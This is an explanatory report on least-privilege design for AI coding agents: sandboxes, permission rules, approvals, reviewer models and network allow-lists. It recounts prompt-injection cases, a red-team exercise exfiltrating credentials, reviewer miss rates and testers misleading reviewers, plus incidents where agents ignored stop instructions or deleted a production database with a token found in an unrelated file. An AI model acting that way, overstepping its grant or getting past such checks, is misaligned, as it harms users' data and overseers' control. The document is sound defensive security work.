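# Least-privilege access and inventories for AI agents

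## AI agents, their tools and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can take actions as well as write text. The model acts through tools, which are functions that read a file, run a command, query a database or send an email. The software around the model, called the agent framework, offers it these tools, carries out its tool calls and applies any permissions the operator has set. Because the model itself produces only text, the damage an agent can do depends on what its tools can reach and on the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) they use.

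Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. For agents, this requires someone to decide what each agent may access and to enforce that decision outside the model. It also requires an agent inventory, which is an up-to-date record of which agents are in use and what access each one has.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The framework assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply requests a tool call, the framework runs it, appends the output to the prompt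 and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

Access control belongs between the model's request and the framework's execution of it. A tool call is structured text that has no effect until another program acts on it, and that program can refuse, or stop and ask the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks each call against the operator's rules in a fixed order, starting with rules that deny, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first matching rule decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. A rule that denies a whole tool also hides that tool from the model. Developers who build on the same software can add their own checks before the rules, but according to Anthropic's developer guide,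 a call approved by such a check is still subject to the deny and ask rules.

### Instructions and permissions

People also try to limit agents by telling them what not to do, and these instructions are easy to confuse with permissions. Codex uses both. The operating system enforces a sandbox that limits what a program can read, write and connect to, and the prompt describes this sandbox to the model. The description keeps the model from attempting things that will fail, but the sandbox would hold without it. If there were only a description, the model could ignore it. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the framework's own command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

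An instruction to an agent can fail, as Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, found in February 2026. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to an email account and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. The request ended with "don't action until I tell you to", according to the post reproduced in Willison (2026). Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the framework replaces a long conversation with a shorter version to fit the model's input limit. The instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting mail and ignored the messages Yue sent from a phone telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

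A mail credential that allowed only reading would have blocked deletion regardless of what the conversation contained. The failure did not appear during weeks of testing because it depended on the size of the inbox.

In their September 2026 survey, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues make the general case that a prompt cannot serve as an enforcement point. They accept that training a model to rank its operator's instructions above other text makes it propose unauthorised actions less often, which leaves less for the outer checks to catch. But a trained model still complies only with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour against every possible input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision to inspect afterwards.

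### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

The rule that would have saved Yue's inbox appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder about computers shared by many users who needed different authority. The rule, least privilege, is one of eight design principles in the paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason they give is that this limits the damage from accidents or errors, rather than from attackers. It also reduces the interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper use less likely.

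The companion principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". A program starts with no access, and someone must justify each permission it gets. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which the user notices quickly, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and normal use may never reveal it. For example, Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program itself, because the same program can be started in other ways. If an allow rule is too narrow, the user is asked an extra question.

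Both principles rely on a third, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. One check at the start is not enough, because authority can change during the work. For an agent, this means that each tool call must be checked, and Surapani and colleagues build their whole analysis around that check.

### Why agents strain the rule

Least privilege requires someone to know what access a job needs. This is roughly possible for a phone app, which has a developer and a fixed purpose. The developer can declare the app's permissions at installation, and a reviewer can compare them with the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has neither, only a request in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab,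 a site where programmers track work on their code. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but gives it access to nothing else on the site or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose write access, but something has to work out the new policy while the agent's context already contains text that strangers wrote. Wiping the context first is safe, but the agent loses whatever it had learned.

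Text from strangers exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. The Record, a news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. Programmers can largely prevent similar attacks on databases in older software by keeping commands and data apart. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this remedy is not available for language models, because the technology does not inherently distinguish the two. It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that someone without authority tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. An agent also cannot simply ignore instructions it finds while working.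 Christodorescu and colleagues note that it learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, and that users want it to adjust its plan to what it discovers.

Models have become better at resisting injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own figures from August 2026. One version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool output succeeded more often, between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time across three versions. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of such indirect attacks. OpenAI's figures are rates per attempt in test environments and do not give the odds of a real breach. An attacker can usually try again, and if attempts were independent,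 a hundred of them at the 2.94% rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC advises limiting what a successful injection can do by controlling which internal systems the AI can access and which actions it can trigger.

The limits are often missing because it is easiest to let an agent inherit whatever its user can do. Surapani and colleagues observe that agents are valuable because they can work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them broad sets of tools and credentials at the start. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes how excess access builds up. A team gives an agent a broad role for reading data. When the workflow grows to include fixing what the agent finds, the team adds write access that is also broader than necessary, and nobody revisits it. Each of an agent's connections to email, files, a ticketing system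 and a code repository may look harmless, but together they may let it do things that no one approved as a whole.

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes rental-management software, lost production data through access that a coding agent had inherited, with no attacker involved. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. According to CX Today's *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds*, it used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The company had created the token for routine work on internet domains, and its founder said they would never have stored it had they known it could also delete production data. The hosting provider kept backups in the same volume. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS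 Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Limiting either the token to domain work or the agent's file access to its task would probably have prevented the deletion.

### Levels at which access can narrow

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels. The coarsest is the set of tools shown to the model. For example, an agent that only answers questions about a calendar doesn't need a payment tool. The next level is the single call, where the check is whether the current step needs the tool. An agent may have good reason to send an email at the end of its work, but not while it is still reading.

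A permitted call can still do harm through its arguments, the values the model fills in, such as a file path, recipient, query or amount. Permission to email one customer is much narrower than permission to email anyone. The fourth level concerns the data a tool returns. A tool can return three fields of a customer record and withhold the rest, so that the model cannot disclose them. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds a design around this idea. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile, and for each task the framework creates a temporary agent, gives it only the data the task requires, and discards that agent at the end.

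The last level is delegation. Many agents hand parts of a job to sub-agents, and a sub-agent that only needs to summarise should not inherit its parent's write access.

Narrowing the permissions for each call separately can still allow harmful combinations of calls. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be legitimate, but reading the file and then emailing its contents is a leak. The survey therefore recommends that checks consider what the agent has already read and done, and it lists limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

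### One task under two grants

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to summarise a folder of supplier invoices, and the agent runs with all of the clerk's rights. It can change any file the clerk can, send mail from the clerk's address, use the saved sign-in to the payment system and connect to any site.

A model error could then do more than produce a bad summary. The agent might decide that two invoices are duplicates and delete one, or "correct" an entry in the accounts, much as the PocketOS agent set out to repair a mismatch. A prompt injection could do worse, and anyone could attempt one by sending an invoice. Surapani and colleagues trace a similar case, in which text inside a message requests a payment and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The payment service pays because the credential is valid. It can verify the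 caller but cannot detect that the request came from text in the message. A fixed key works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copied the clerk's credentials could do whatever the clerk can, without using the agent, until someone revoked the key.

In the second arrangement the agent has one tool, which reads files in that folder and has no network access. The agent can no longer delete, pay or send anything, although the framework still sends the invoices' contents to the model's provider unless the model runs on the same machine. A model error now means a wrong total or a missing invoice. Least privilege doesn't ensure that the summary is correct, so an injection can still present a fraudster's bank details as the supplier's new ones, and a clerk who trusts the summary may make the payment by hand.

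The harm a stolen credential can do depends largely on where the folder is. If it is on the clerk's own disk, the agent needs no credential for it, and the main credential left to steal is the framework's key to the model provider, which a thief could use to run up charges. If the folder is in cloud storage, the agent needs a token and a connection to that one service. A thief would use the token from another machine, where the agent's sandbox does not apply. Only limits that the storage service enforces would then help, such as allowing the token only to read this folder and only until this evening.

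With the narrower grant, the agent cannot check an invoice against the original order or write to a supplier about a discrepancy. When the clerk wants either done, somebody has to widen the access and remember to narrow it again afterward.

### Why limits need a list

Organizations need records to remember to narrow an agent's access after widening it. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. Its plan for the next 30 to 90 days begins with an inventory of agent identities, before the removal of broad roles, because nobody can review the access of an agent they do not know about. An inventory also helps after a key is stolen, since its owner has to know which agents use the key and what will stop working in order to revoke it safely.

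Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege reduces the number of programs that someone must audit when a question arises about the misuse of a privilege. That benefit depends on knowing which programs hold the privilege. Their glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and as the unit of accountability. An agent that borrows its user's sign-in is not a separate principal, so its actions will appear in the logs as the user's.

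Surapani and colleagues describe unregistered agents that work through shared keys, access that users have delegated to them, or credentials left on a local machine. The services these agents call may see only a generic key, so an action can't be traced to a particular agent. The survey recommends recording, for each agent, which tools it can call, which data sources can influence it, which sub-agents it can create and who is accountable for it. It adds that burdensome procedures lead people to run agents without registering them, so registration has to be easier than bypassing it.

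## File access: read-only defaults, writable folders and approvals

The invoice agent could read only one folder and didn't need to write anything. A coding agent has to change files and run programs that other people wrote, so its framework must allow some changes and block others. Codex and Claude Code both do this by combining permission rules and approvals, which determine whether a command may start, with a sandbox, which limits what the command can access while it runs.

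### One command in Codex and Claude Code

Suppose a developer asks an agent to rebuild a web application, and the agent requests a shell command that runs the project's build script. The script writes compiled files into the project folder. The developer may not know that the script also tries to save a cache elsewhere in their home directory.

Suppose a developer is using Codex, and it needs to run a script that writes compiled files to the project folder and also writes to the home directory. Codex compares the command with any rules that the user or an administrator has written. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a rule can allow, forbid or require a prompt for commands that start with particular words when they run outside the sandbox. If no rule applies, Codex in its usual setting for local work starts the script inside the sandbox without asking. The compiled files appear in the project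 folder, but the operating system blocks the write to the home directory and the script gets an error. Codex can then ask the developer to approve running the command outside the sandbox. If the developer declines, Codex has to find another way or stop.

Claude Code also checks its deny, ask and allow rules first. If none of them applies, the permission mode determines which actions need approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer before the script starts. In auto mode, a second model reviews the command instead. An approved command runs with all of the developer's access unless the sandbox is on. According to Anthropic, the sandbox was off by default in October 2026.

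When the sandbox is on with "auto-allow" selected, the script starts without a prompt and the operating system blocks its access to the cache, as in Codex. Claude may then retry the command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, Claude asks the developer about the retry, and in auto mode it sends the retry to the second model. A stricter sandbox setting prevents these retries.

A permission rule checks a command's text before the command runs, and here that text is only the name of a script. The sandbox restricts the running process, so its limits apply "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic puts it. Without the sandbox, approving the build script would also have given it access to the cache.

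### What Seatbelt and bubblewrap enforce

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing framework. Codex launches each command with a Seatbelt profile that lists what the process may do in the user's chosen mode. When the process tries to open a file for writing, the operating system checks the profile and returns an error if the file lies outside the permitted folders.

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a program that restricts a process's view of the file system and makes the folders it may not change read-only. Claude Code's version also allows network access only through a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each destination. Codex adds seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a process's requests to the core of the operating system. In Claude Code, seccomp is optional and blocks local sockets, the channels between programs on one machine. Without that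 block, a sandboxed command might get a more privileged program to act for it.

A build script typically starts many other programs, such as a compiler and a package manager. The operating system applies the limits to the first process, and every process started from it inherits them and cannot remove them. Otherwise a script could get around the limits by starting a second program to do what it could not do itself. Codex can therefore run Git, package managers and test suites without a separate rule for each program they call.

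As of October 2026, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if bubblewrap is missing or the platform is unsupported, unless an administrator or user has set it to exit instead. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, since a missing package leads to more access. When bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Codex displays a warning and falls back to a bundled helper. Codex also has its own Windows sandbox, while Claude Code has none for native Windows.

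### Read-only, workspace and full access

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions* listed three built-in profiles for file access in Codex: `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`. They were part of a beta feature meant to replace older sandbox settings with similar names. The read-only profile lets commands inspect files but not change them. The workspace profile allows changes inside the project folder and the system's temporary folders, and keeps the network off unless the user enables it. The third profile removes the sandbox's restrictions on both files and network.

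The approval policy is a separate setting. A team can combine read-only access with a policy of never asking for approval, which suits an automated check that should report problems without fixing them. OpenAI calls running with no sandbox and no approval prompts "full access", and in that mode only the model's own behaviour restrains it.

Users can also write profiles that mark each path as readable, writable or denied. When entries conflict, the more specific path takes precedence, and if two entries name the same path, a denial takes precedence. A profile can therefore make a project writable while denying access to its `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords and keys.

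The sandbox protects some files and folders even inside a writable project folder. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026), Codex keeps its own configuration folders read-only, along with the `.git` folder, which holds the project's recorded history. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings, to shell startup files and to the parts of `.git` that can launch programs. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit such files could grant itself permissions, or add a program that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. Because Codex protects the whole `.git` folder, a sandboxed command that ruins a file cannot also ruin the history needed to restore it. However, recording a new version of the project means writing to that folder, so it should need approval.

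### Where an agent starts

Both products have a read-only setting, but neither uses it for most interactive work. The table shows the access an agent gets by default.

| Product and situation | Starting access | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, folder under version control | Can change files in the project; asks before going outside it or using the network | June 2026 |
| Codex, folder without version control | Read-only | June 2026 |
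| Claude Code, interactive session in a terminal or the VS Code editor | Auto mode: can change files in the working folder; a second model reviews most other actions | November 2026 |
| Claude Code, automated run | Manual mode with nobody to ask, so it refuses anything that needs approval and has no prior permission | November 2026 |
| Claude Code, auto mode unavailable or switched off | Manual mode: can read, asks before most other actions | November 2026 |

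Version control tools such as Git record successive versions of files. They make bad edits reversible, which is a plausible reason for the distinction, though they can't restore work that nobody had recorded. OpenAI describes the Codex settings as recommendations that the program makes at launch, and Codex may also stay read-only until the user confirms that they trust the folder. According to OpenAI, the ChatGPT desktop app, which also runs Codex, used the same workspace access in September 2026 and had the user review requests. Users had to enable the looser modes in the app's settings before they could select them. These details may have changed, because OpenAI updates Codex often and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists a version from November 18, 2026.

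Claude Code used to be read-only by default, with a prompt before almost every change or command, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. Manual mode still works this way, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September 2026) says that it runs only reads without asking. But on August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, it had extended this default to interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations whose accounts it has configured for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Older descriptions of Claude Code may therefore lead readers to expect prompts that no longer appear by default.

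### What read-only leaves exposed

Restricting where an agent can write does not protect secrets it can read. In October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox limited changes to a few folders but by default let commands read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name them. Users can also mask a credential so that a command receives only a placeholder, and a proxy inserts the real value into requests to approved destinations.

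A read-only disk would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent only had to read the token and the deletion happened on someone else's computer. Claude Code has since added a prompt in auto mode that appears the first time a file tool reads outside the working folders. The user can then block all such reads from then on. No prompt appears in automated or background runs, and the reads go ahead unless someone has set the block.

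The other gap is that some tools run outside the sandbox. Claude Code sandboxes shell commands and the programs they start, but its built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead. The built-in reading tool can therefore open a file that the sandbox hides from shell commands, unless a permission rule also blocks it. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in its work, have the user's full access. So do local servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Codex sandboxes both commands and its built-in file operations, but not tools from outside servers.

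To cover everything, the user has to put a boundary around the whole agent. Anthropic compared the options in November 2026. Its sandbox runtime, still a research preview, wraps the entire Claude Code process in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. A container gives the process its own file system but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine isolates the agent most strongly because it has its own kernel. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended runs, and it tells users to add one of these outer boundaries whenever they use the mode that skips approval prompts.

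Even inside an outer boundary, an agent needs enough access to do its job. It can damage the project if the project folder is writable, and leak what it reads if the network is open. Anthropic also warns that if configuration files are writable inside the boundary, a session could add a hook or permission rule that takes effect outside the boundary the next time someone starts Claude Code normally. It advises users to deny writes to those files and review the writable folders after an unattended run.

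### How approvals widen access

When an agent reaches a limit, someone can approve the action, and the form of the approval determines how long the extra access lasts. In Codex, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. A written rule also applies to future sessions until someone removes it. A single approval would let the build script write to its cache today, but a rule allowing the build command would also permit whatever the script does next month.

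In Claude Code, an allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying that command outside the sandbox, with no prompt. A user who only wanted to stop approval prompts for the build may also have removed its file limits. Both companies' documentation points to a narrower remedy, adding the one folder the command needs to the list of writable folders and keeping the command in the sandbox.

OpenAI (2026) published its internal Codex settings in May. Administrators allowed staff to use Codex with read-only or workspace access, but not full access. The company added its engineers' usual development folder to the writable area. It also let certain commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that view proposed code changes or read server logs. Each rule covers a specific program and action, so permission to view a proposed change does not include permission to accept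 it.

Many users write much broader rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so allowing one permits almost as much as allowing every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similar rules at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

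Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules in auto mode and restores them when the user switches modes. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

### The 84% fall in prompts

Sandboxing can reduce the number of approvals people have to give. Anthropic reports that in its internal use, sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%", but it doesn't give the number of users or sessions, the period or the method of comparison. It also doesn't report how much harm occurred with and without the sandbox, so the claim of safety is based on the sandbox's design rather than on measured outcomes.

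One would expect a large fall in prompts, because the auto-allow option removes them for commands that run inside the sandbox. The figure therefore mainly suggests that most of what Anthropic's staff had been approving could run within the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's internal use looks similar. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, Trębacz and colleagues count 9,280 that stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Anthropic's comparison also appears to date from before auto mode, when nearly every command led to a prompt. Someone who now starts in auto mode would see a much smaller fall, because that mode already leaves few prompts to remove.

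### Approval fatigue

Both companies cite approval fatigue as part of their case for removing prompts, meaning that people who must approve many requests stop reading them. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figures. These rates don't prove inattention, since most requests may be harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. This difference at most suggests inattention, because users may reject a safe plan when they want something else.

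An experiment that Anthropic reported in August gives better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

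The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so 13.6% may understate the care that developers take on real projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The artificial setting doesn't explain the decline over a session as easily, because the testers had nothing to lose at any point, although those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The human check also added little to the automatic one. People stopped only six commands that the model let through, and 110 got past both.

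### Review by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both send approval requests to a second model instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same and the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need approval. If the reviewer refuses, Codex receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the refusal. The agent's current turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code has similar thresholds, after which an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

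Claude Code sends its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content its tools returned. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and a prompt injection in a web page never reaches the reviewer. However, the reviewer lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer also sees relevant tool output and the agent's visible updates, which give it more context but expose it to hostile text. Neither reviewer sees the agent's private reasoning.

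Both companies have published error rates.

| Reviewer | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early version | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, early version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code, early version | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code, 2026, after hardening | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | Missed 7%, down from 12% |
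| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | Missed 0.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |

The 17% figure covers the kind of failure closest to the one at PocketOS, where an agent went too far in trying to help. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who already checks every action carefully.

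The two companies used different tests, so OpenAI's 9.7% does not show that its reviewer is better. The 0.9% depends on counting every request a user approved as harmless, but approval fatigue is a reason to doubt those approvals.

In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran both products through the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because the same models without any review let through only 0.09% on average. The effect of review is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

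Evidence from real use is weaker because users chose their own approval modes, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded how harmful the agents' actions were. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

A reviewer also has some of the same weaknesses as instructions. If a user tells Claude not to publish anything yet, the auto mode reviewer treats this as a reason to block publication. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove it, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that has to hold. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it does not protect against a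 model that deliberately hides its intent.

Neither reviewer examines everything the agent does. Auto-review doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, and Claude Code allows most edits in the working folder without review. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running software systems. Of the actions that should have been stopped, 81% went ahead, and many of these were file edits that never reached the reviewer. Such edits may be harmless in an ordinary project, but not in a folder whose files control live servers. OpenAI advises setting narrow writable folders and command rules first, and leaving the reviewer only the requests that remain.

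## Network denial and lists of approved destinations

Writable folders and command rules limit what an agent can change on the computer where it runs. But if the agent has an open network connection, it can still send out anything it can read, bring in text or code that strangers wrote, and change systems that belong to other people, as the PocketOS agent did at the company's hosting provider.

Network denial is a setting that blocks outgoing connections unless someone has allowed them. The exceptions are usually a list of permitted destinations, called an allow-list.

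### Why file and network limits need each other

Claude Code's sandbox limits both network and file access because Anthropic considers either limit ineffective alone. Anthropic argues that if the network is open, an agent influenced by an attacker could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. If the file system is open, the agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for instance by changing a startup file that the user's terminal later runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code now has a setting that turns off the file limits and keeps the network ones, but Anthropic warns that with this setting, even a locked allow-list reduces but does not eliminate the risk of a command widening its own access.

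Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup but also asked it to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences against prompt injection had nothing unusual to detect. A network limit alone would have blocked the upload, and a file limit alone would have kept Claude from reading the credentials. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate is not an estimate of how often such tricks work in general.

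### One connection through Claude Code's proxy

A build script running in the sandbox might try to download a package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. On Linux, the script runs in a separate network namespace with no connection to the real network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy. The proxy runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox, and makes connections for the script. Environment variables give the package manager the proxy's address.

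The proxy compares the hostname with the user's lists. If npm is on the allow list, the download goes ahead. If it is on the deny list, the proxy refuses in every permission mode. If it is on neither, the script normally waits while Claude Code asks the developer, who can allow the host for the session or save a rule for future sessions. In auto mode, Claude instead names the hosts that a command needs, and the second model reviews them together with the command. Its approval opens those hosts only to that command while it runs.

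An approved hostname can still resolve to an unexpected address, so the proxy also looks up the address. It blocks names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to certain internal addresses, such as the one cloud servers use to get information about themselves. Codex makes a similar check and by default also blocks addresses on private networks, which Claude Code allows approved names to reach.

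Some programs ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers and plain `ssh`. Inside Claude Code's sandbox they can't connect even to an approved host, because the proxy is the only route out. *Connection Escrow* (2026) points out that if a framework only sets the proxy variables, a program that opens its own connection bypasses the check. The barrier is therefore the lack of a direct route, and the proxy makes exceptions to it. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in restricted environments, creates the same barrier with a firewall rule that rejects traffic from the agent's user account unless it goes through the proxy.

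Like the file limits, Claude Code's proxy covers only sandboxed shell commands. Hooks, local MCP servers and the built-in tool for fetching web pages can bypass it. GitHub says the firewall for its coding agent, Copilot, similarly does not cover MCP servers or the steps that prepare the agent's environment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that the same limits on outgoing traffic should apply to browsing, email, messaging and shell commands. It found that, as of May 2026, only some agents had even basic network filtering.

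### What each level of access permits

Between no network and an open one, there are two intermediate settings that permit different kinds of work.

| Setting | Work it permits | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Editing, building and testing with software already installed | Whatever tools outside the sandbox can reach |
| Cached web content | Looking up documentation and other published pages | The agent may read hostile or outdated text |
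| Allow-list | Installing packages and using chosen services | Everything that the approved services let a caller do |
| Open access | Live browsing, and any download or online service | Data can go anywhere, and anyone's text or code can come in |

By default, Codex's web search reads cached copies of web pages from an index that OpenAI maintains. The search tool is separate from the network access of shell commands, so an agent can look up an error message while its commands remain offline.

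ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, limits browsing to cached pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, this keeps live requests from leaving the company's controlled network, so the owner of a hostile site cannot collect data from them. But a cached page can still contain a prompt injection, which can distort the answer. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also disables features including deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and search results may be stale or missing. Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex.

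### Defaults in Codex, Claude Code and Copilot

On a user's own machine, Codex keeps commands offline by default unless someone approves an exception. A user can turn on network access in the settings, but this opens every destination unless the user also turns on a proxy with domain rules. The newer permission profiles work similarly, and OpenAI advises defining domain rules in most profiles that allow network access. Someone who only wants to let Codex install a package could easily give it access to far more of the network than it needs.

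Codex's cloud version gives setup scripts full internet access but removes it before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users who want the agent online can start with an empty list of approved domains, a preset list of about 70 domains for common software dependencies, or no restriction. They can also limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which are meant for retrieving information.

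Claude Code's allow-list starts empty, but the sandbox that enforces it is off unless the user turns it on. Until then, only permission rules, prompts or the reviewing model can stop a shell command from reaching the internet. Even with the sandbox on, the mode that skips approval prompts lets commands connect to unlisted hosts unless someone has locked the list. A strict setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts instead of prompting the user, and administrators can prevent developers from adding hosts to the list.

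Copilot's firewall is on by default, and its recommended allow-list permits access to package registries and common sources of system software. Copilot therefore has more network access than an offline Codex session, but it can install dependencies without any configuration.

OpenAI offers users an open network setting for Codex but restricts its own staff's use more tightly. Under the policy it published in May 2026, Codex can reach expected destinations automatically, cannot reach some others, and needs approval for unfamiliar domains. The sample settings allow Microsoft's sign-in service and all of OpenAI's own subdomains, and block pastebin.com, where users can post text. Web search uses only the cache. OpenAI also uses Auto-review for requests that cross the sandbox boundary, so a second model may approve a new domain. Codex logs what the proxy allows and refuses, and OpenAI uses the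 logs to see how often the network limits block or interrupt work.

### Approved domains with many users

A domain on an allow-list may host material from thousands of unrelated people. OpenAI's preset list includes github.com. An agent that can download a trusted library from there can also download a stranger's code, and with a credential that permits uploads, it may also be able to publish files there. OpenAI notes that domain rules limit where traffic goes but do not establish whether a destination is trustworthy.

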